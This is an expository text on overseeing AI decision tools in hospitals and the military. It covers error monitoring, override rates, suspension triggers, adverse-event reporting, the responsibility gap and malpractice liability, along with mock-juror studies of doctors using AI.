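### Noticing a decline

Because outcomes arrive late, a hospital should monitor distribution shift, the number of missing inputs and the share of cases flagged. A change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become worse. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that a stable average can hide a decline in one group. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% in a group that makes up a tenth of true cases, and stays at 80% for everyone else, overall sensitivity only falls to 77%.

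Experts can then check a random sample of decisions and compare the number of errors with a limit fixed in advance. If the accepted error rate is 1% and they check 200 decisions a month, they should find about two errors. An alarm set at six or more errors in a month would go off by chance about once in five years. If the error rate rose to 4%, the alarm would go off in about four months out of five.

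Staff need a running total to catch slower declines. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several monitoring systems that use these totals, called cumulative sum charts. In a simple version, staff add the number of errors above three each month, or subtract the number below three, and never let the total go below zero. Four errors a month would never break the rule of six, but the running total would reach six after six months.

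### Reading override rates

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, because reviewers with the same rate may catch very different numbers of errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and two reviewers each reject 20, both have an override rate of 2%. But one may have rejected 20 wrong recommendations, while the other skimmed and rejected 19 right ones and one wrong one.

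An override rate near zero, like the Utah doctors' high rate of agreement, may mean that the advice is good or that people accept it out of habit. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, retells the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. The machine stopped so often with unexplained error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. It gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal, while the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible.

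*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode 1.7% of an AI's diagnoses when its confidence was 90–99%, and interprets this as well-founded trust. That may be correct, but the override rate would also be low if clinicians simply deferred to high confidence scores.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, or 60%. Their most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would measure the blood pressure again. That is a sensible reason if they then did so, but the override rate doesn't show whether they did. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override can also be a response to a duplicate message or a known exception.

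To interpret the rate, someone who can't see the software's advice should judge a random sample of cases in which it was accepted and cases in which it was rejected. Planting errors is a direct way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Splitting the figures by ward and seniority also helps, as *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends. If senior specialists reject most alerts and junior doctors accept most, the average hides a problem with the alerts, the training or both. An army could compare day and night shifts in the same way.

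### When to suspend a system

People find it harder to switch off a system once they depend on it, so they should agree on the conditions beforehand. Reasonable triggers include:

- a single event that the system was never supposed to cause, such as an attack on a hospital
- more errors in the monthly sample than the agreed limit
- a change to the software or its data sources without a new test
- reviewers who miss most planted errors, or a workload that leaves them no time to look
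- a log with so many gaps that nobody can tell how the system is doing

Operators can suspend a system partially. A clinic, for example, can go back to having a doctor approve every case, or stop using the software for one drug. Turning a system off can also cause harm, because a ship under missile attack needs its gun, and a region without eye specialists may have no other screening. The plan must therefore include what people will do instead.

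It must also say who decides. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on medical technology safety, told hospital buyers in November to settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between the authority to override one decision, to suspend a system across a unit, and to restart it. A nurse on duty should be able to stop a system at once, but restarting it should probably be left to someone who isn't under pressure to clear the waiting list.

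Many institutions have no lasting arrangement of this kind, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*. Schabacker also announced that the FDA had hired ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in real hospitals, but he gave no timetable.

### Adverse-event reports in medicine

One hospital's monitoring can't reveal a fault that occurs once a year in each of 500 hospitals. The United States therefore requires device makers, importers and hospitals to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.

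Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the 943 reports they could link to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two product types, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of them. Those products were not necessarily the most dangerous, since their makers may have been the most diligent reporters, and nobody knows how often people used each device. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% didn't state whether the reporter was a health professional, and about a third had no date. The database listed two deaths, but neither report indicated that the device was to blame.

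Filling out the forms better would still leave many AI faults undetected. If a model gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may be working properly, because one in five such patients should turn out healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no single patient's report can show this. Babic and colleagues also found no way to report gradual changes in a model's patient population.

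A rise in reports of problems after AI is added to a medical device does not prove that the AI caused them. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the system in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA has since received at least 100, in which at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi when something went wrong. AI could have caused the increase, but so could wider use or more willingness to report. To find the cause, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and logs of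 what the screen showed.

Recalls suggest that the reports also miss many problems. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in the FDA database or in safety notices from 18 European countries. Reports of near misses could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but they made up only 4% of the 266 reports in another analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm*.

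The FDA announced that a new platform would take over device reports by the end of May 2026 and publish them in real time, but faster publication won't fill in the blank fields. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before it approves devices based on generative AI and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be hard to defend if the monitoring consisted mainly of reports like these.

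### Civilian-casualty assessments in war

The US military assesses allegations that its strikes killed civilians. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of these assessments, covering air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and published its findings in December 2021. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the investigation.

Assessors accepted 216 of the allegations as more likely true than not. They interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed allegations because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. In many cases, the command that approved the strike also examined it. No record included a finding of wrongdoing. After one strike in Syria in 2016, the military reported 85 dead fighters, while the newspaper found that the bombs had killed more than 120 villagers.

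The documents contain little about AI, because people chose these targets before systems like Maven were widely used, but they show how much a military can fail to learn about its own strikes. A hospital usually has the patient's body, scans and notes, and the family can hire a lawyer. An assessor watching a few seconds of video has far less evidence, and the people who know the most about a strike may live in enemy territory.

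Both channels often rely on organisations to report harm they may themselves have caused. The Pentagon reduced that conflict of interest in its unpublished Minab inquiry by choosing a general from outside Centcom. A better military channel would take testimony from witnesses on the ground and link each allegation to the strike log, so investigators could see what the software proposed and what the officer checked.

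### The responsibility gap

Even with a perfect log, it can be unclear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules that its makers did not write and its operators can't foresee.
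3. Neither group therefore has enough control to be responsible for everything it does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. For some harms, then, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could say they had warned of the weapon's limits, and the commander could say the weapon chose its own target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

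Critics mostly dispute Matthias's first step. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite because he knew the risk. By the same reasoning, a commander is responsible for sending an unpredictable weapon into a town, a maker for selling it with poor tests, and a buyer for ignoring those tests. Many current systems also don't learn after release, so people can test the same version they will use.

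This reply works well when somebody was careless, but it is weaker when everyone took reasonable care and the system still killed a civilian. Nobody then seems to deserve blame, as after some bridge collapses, though someone may still owe the family an explanation and compensation. Sparrow would not accept that for a killing in war. A more practical difficulty is that when many people share the work, each may have made only a small mistake. Naming one person in advance who must answer for the system's use would help with that.

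### The moral crumple zone

The wrong person can also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that a signal had been sent to close a valve. Operators thought this meant the valve was closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the blame went to the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading light.

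The instructions for medical software can leave clinicians to take the blame for errors they had little control over. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision. This is hard to apply to software that works without a health professional. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from AI, and 41% favoured sharing it between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

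An investigator can judge whether blaming an operator is fair by asking whether a competent person with the same screen, workload and orders would have caught the error. If most would have missed it, replacing the operator won't prevent similar errors.

### One wrong decision under three kinds of law

In a hypothetical case, an army field hospital uses software to rank wounded patients by urgency. The maker trained it on young soldiers, and it underrates internal bleeding in older people. It ranks a 70-year-old civilian last. The doctor on duty accepts the ranking after 20 seconds without examining the patient, who bleeds to death. The commander had heard of two similar errors the month before but kept the software in use.

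Under the criminal doctrine of *command responsibility* in the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A careless ranking is probably not a war crime, and software isn't a subordinate that can commit one. The commander would probably escape this charge despite the two warnings, though a military court could still punish neglect of duty. The result would change if doctors had knowingly left wounded civilians until last.

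To win a *malpractice* claim against the doctor, the family must show that the doctor owed the patient care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor, and thereby caused the death. Accepting the software's ranking without examining a bleeding man looks like a breach. To prove causation, the family must show that he would probably have lived if someone had treated him sooner. The hospital may also be liable, either for the doctor's carelessness or for continuing to use the software. The standard can also change so that failing to consider an AI's advice is a breach. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses when a well-tested AI becomes so established that patients can reasonably expect their doctor to consider it.

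In a *product liability* claim against the maker, the family must show that the software's defective design or lack of a necessary warning caused the death. The claim is strong if the maker knew about the weakness in older patients and didn't disclose it. If the instructions excluded patients over 65, the hospital bears more of the blame. The maker will also argue that the doctor had the final say. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A new EU directive defines it as one and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

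More than one of these people can be liable. But in a real war the family might get no compensation, because governments are often immune from claims over combat operations. American law also protects some contractors that build what the military specified. Civilian patients have more options, including contract claims like those in the nH Predict lawsuits. Doctronic has said it carries malpractice insurance for its software, which could help pay a successful claim.

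### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In American malpractice cases, juries often decide whether a doctor was reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults an invented case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. A patient with ovarian cancer received either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults:

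| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose got neither of these modest increases. A sample of 248 German doctors also judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

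Radiologists face a stronger version of the same pressure. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They sided with the patient 72.9% of the time if AI had spotted the bleed, and 50.0% if AI had missed it too. A radiologist who sees nothing wrong may therefore order an unnecessary scan to avoid disagreeing with the software. Fear of lawsuits is also likely to lower the override rates that hospitals monitor.

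The way doctors work can reduce that pressure. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where AI had flagged a bleed but the radiologist missed it. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. Still, a hospital that logs a radiologist's own reading before showing the AI's gives the radiologist some protection and gives investigators a record of the radiologist's independent judgment.
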